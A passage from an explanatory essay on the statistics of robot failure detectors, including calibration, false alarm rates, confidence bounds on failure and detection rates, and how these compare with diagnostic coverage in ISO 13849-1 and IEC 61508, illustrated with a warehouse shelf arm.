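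The wording in *Robot-WATCHDOG* is plainer. Its detector tracks objects in the camera images and compares their paths and relative motion with human demonstrations. The researchers say calibration sets the threshold from a chosen level without tuning on failures. Because they use the uncorrected quantile, they "treat the resulting level as approximate", and they describe it as indicative in an appendix.

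The correction matters at their sample sizes. They had 100 demonstrations for each of their own two tasks and kept 50 per task for calibration, the same number as the shelf arm's developer. They then split those 50 again, as the band method requires. If 25 demonstrations set the width, the uncorrected quantile would allow a false alarm rate of 2/26, or 7.7%, instead of the nominal 5%.

They also describe the share of failures flagged as a measure of safety, and the share of normal behaviour left alone as a measure of operational efficiency. Other papers could use the same terms. In these terms, calibrating on 50 successes gives the shelf arm a guarantee about efficiency.

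Their headline figures, though, are averages over levels α from 80% to 95%, at which the band would permit alarms in most successful runs, and they are calculated per time step, not per run. At those levels, the better of their two scores left about 91% of normal steps unflagged on their own two tasks, but the share of successful runs without an alarm could be lower. If ten steps of a 100-step pick set off an alarm, 90% of its steps are unflagged and the robot still stops.

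The score flagged 55% of the failure steps when the robot sorted waste on a conveyor belt and all of them when it sorted vegetables. One flagged step is enough to catch a failed run, so a detector that flags 55% of failure steps might catch every failed run or little more than half of them.

### What the five discarded attempts add

The fifty successes alone don't show how often the arm fails. The developer might have needed 51 attempts to collect them, or 5,000. Knowing that there were 55 attempts, and so five failures, puts a limit on the failure rate p. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which five or fewer failures in 55 attempts would happen only 5% of the time:

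Σ (from k = 0 to 5) C(55, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ = 0.05, which gives p = 18.2%.

The limit is the same whether the developer planned 55 attempts in advance or stopped at the fiftieth success, because both calculations use the probability of getting at least fifty successes in 55 attempts.

Unflagged failures are a subset of all failures, so at most 18.2% of all picks fail unflagged. This is the per-rollout figure from the previous section, not the miss rate. The limit would be the same without the detector. From the count alone, a developer can lower it only by improving the policy or watching more attempts.

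The limit also holds only while conditions stay the same. In Close Box, the failure rate rose from 9%, about the shelf arm's rate, to 59% with unfamiliar boxes. In Cover Object, it rose from 2% to 97% when the researchers moved the object. A limit computed from familiar runs would have been badly wrong in both cases.

If the developer kept the recordings of the five failures, running the detector on them gives some evidence of how well it detects failures. The table gives limits at 95% confidence. The third column is approximate because, strictly, the developer should fix the threshold before making the attempts it counts.

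| What the developer kept | Failures caught, at least | Picks that fail unflagged, at most |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 successes only | No limit | No limit |
| The successes and the number of failures | No limit | 18% |
| Recordings as well, and the detector flags none of the five | No limit | 18% |
| Recordings as well, and it flags three of the five | 19% | 11% |
| Recordings as well, and it flags all five | 55% | 5.3% |

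Even if the detector catches all five failures in a test, the developer can claim with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 55% of failures. To claim at least 95% with the same confidence, the developer would need 59 failures without a miss, or 93 with one miss. At one failure in eleven attempts, collecting 59 failures takes about 650 attempts. That is a lot of work for one arm but not much for a warehouse that makes 1,000 picks a day, as long as someone records which picks failed.

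The developer could also use the five failure recordings to set the threshold, as Luo and colleagues did with unsafe examples. If the alarm sounds at or above the lowest of the five failure scores, the probability of missing a new failure is at most 1/6, or about 17%, averaged over calibration sets. This may cause many false alarms. If the lowest failure score is 4 and half of all successes exceed 4, the arm stops during half of its good picks, and the developer can no longer claim the 5% limit on false alarms.

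### Claims about a named kind of failure

A developer who wants to say more about failures can narrow the claim to one kind of failure. This restricts the alternative, as the results on learnable detection in images also required. Such a claim has three parts, which might read as follows for dropped jars.

- The kind of failure: the jar slips from the gripper after the arm has lifted it.
- The assumed separation: the highest scores of such picks are normally distributed with the same spread as those of successes, and average three standard deviations higher. At the idealized threshold of 1.645, the detector then misses about 9% of them.
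- The test: with the threshold already fixed, the detector flagged 19 of 20 dropped jars before they landed, so it catches at least 78% of such drops with 95% confidence.

Stating the separation gives other people something to refute. If the detector had flagged only 12 of the 20 jars, that would be strong evidence against the assumption, because a detector with a true miss rate of 9% would do that badly in only about one in 5,000 such tests. Without a test, the second part is only a guess, though the warehouse can still dispute it.

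Twenty staged drops of the same jar from the same shelf are weaker evidence than drops of twenty different jars. Staged drops may also be easier to catch than natural ones, as the induced failures in the surgical-robot study were. The developer also has to name the kind of failure before seeing the results, because a detector can do well on some kind by chance. If a detector catches half the failures of every kind and the developer stages five failures of each of ten kinds, there is a 27% chance that it catches all five of at least one kind and wrongly seems reliable there.

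Agia and colleagues write that Sentinel detects "over 97% of unknown failures" across simulated and real tasks. That figure is an average over the failures in their tests, so it may not apply to another robot. Sentinel caught all the erratic failures in Close Box, 96% of the calm ones there, 88% of those in Cover Object and ten out of ten with the real chair. Listing the four results separately would have been better, because someone with a new task could see which tested task was closest to theirs. Giving counts also helps readers judge the evidence. STAC alone caught eight of the ten chair failures, and that result by itself supports a detection rate of at least 49%.

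Naming the kinds of failure a detector can't detect is just as useful. *Robot-WATCHDOG* reports that its detector follows only the centre point of each object, so it can't capture failures of orientation. On the shelf arm, such a detector would miss a jar that lands in the bin upside down. A warehouse could cover that gap with a simple separate check, but only if someone tells it about the gap.

### Diagnostic coverage

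Engineers who design safety controls for conventional machines have long used a measure close to the detection rate, called diagnostic coverage. It is the share of all conceivable dangerous failures that are detected. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer et al., 2019) explains the measure for ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related controls on machinery.

IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, uses the same ratio. A final draft of its second part, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1999), gives the calculation.

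1. List the ways in which each component can fail, and work out what each failure would do to the safety system if there were no automatic tests.
2. Sort the failures into safe ones, such as those that lead to a safe shutdown, and dangerous ones.
3. Estimate how often each dangerous failure occurs.
4. Estimate what fraction of each dangerous failure the automatic tests detect.
5. Divide the total rate of detected dangerous failures by the total rate of all dangerous failures.

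This ratio doesn't include false alarms. By the draft's definitions, an unnecessary stop of the shelf arm would normally be a safe failure, which step 5 leaves out. A developer who knows only that the detector interrupts at most 5% of good picks therefore has no values for steps 3 and 4, and the coverage could be anything from 0 to 100%.

The calculation for the arm might look like this if the developer had tested three dangerous failures. All the numbers are invented.

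| Dangerous failure | Share of dangerous failures | Detected in tests | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar slips and breaks | 60% | 95% | 57% |
| Arm knocks over the neighbouring box | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Arm keeps pressing against the shelf | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 81% |

ISO 13849-1 sorts coverage into four classes: none (below 60%), low (60% to below 90%), medium (90% to below 99%) and high (99% or more). In the simplified procedure, engineers calculate with the lower end of the class, so the arm's 81% would count as 60%. This rounding down is meant to keep the estimate conservative.

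The standards allow several kinds of evidence. The most precise is the analysis of failure modes in the list above. The simpler method preferred in ISO 13849-1 is to look up a conservative value for a typical test in an annex. Hauke and colleagues warn that this needs particular care, because the effectiveness of some tests depends heavily on the application. For example, detecting a fault from its effect on the process can have a coverage from 0 to 99%. STAC's results similarly varied with the task.

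The IEC draft also allows engineers to simulate faults on a computer model of the circuits and to support the analysis with field data, at a one-sided confidence limit of at least 70%. None of these methods relies only on records of normal operation. Even the values in the annex depend on a judgement about which faults a test can reveal.

Hauke and colleagues write that a test counts only if the machine then reaches a safe state in time. For a common single-channel design, they consider it sufficient to test 100 times as often as the machine needs the safety function. An alarm that goes off as the jar hits the floor would not count toward coverage, although some robotics papers would count it as a detection.

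The comparison is limited because diagnostic coverage concerns faults in the safety system's hardware, such as a welded relay contact or a broken sensor. The IEC 61508 definition in Schneider Electric's *diagnostic coverage* entry refers explicitly to dangerous hardware failures. A policy reaching for the wrong jar on working hardware isn't such a failure, so a developer can't simply report a failure detector's detection rate as diagnostic coverage under the standard. Engineers can also make a fairly complete list of the ways a relay fails, but nobody can do this for a learned policy. At most, a developer can report coverage of a list of failures and include that list.

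These standards are also changing. According to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page, the current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, and the third should arrive in early 2027. Voting on part 2 of the third edition closed in November 2026, and Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3* entry lists new requirements on diagnostic functions among the changes. The classes above come from the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, and a newer edition came out in 2023.

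The developer of the shelf arm could still use the classes as a benchmark. The table shows how many failures in a row a detector must catch to reach each class, both at 70% confidence, the minimum the IEC draft sets for field data, and at the 95% used above. Neither standard prescribes this calculation for a learned detector.

| Class | Detection rate to show | Failures caught without a miss, 70% confidence | Failures caught without a miss, 95% confidence |
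|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 3 | 6 |
| Medium | 90% | 12 | 29 |
| High | 99% | 120 | 299 |

If the detector had flagged all five discarded failures, the developer could claim the low class at 70% confidence but would need a sixth flagged failure to claim it at 95%.
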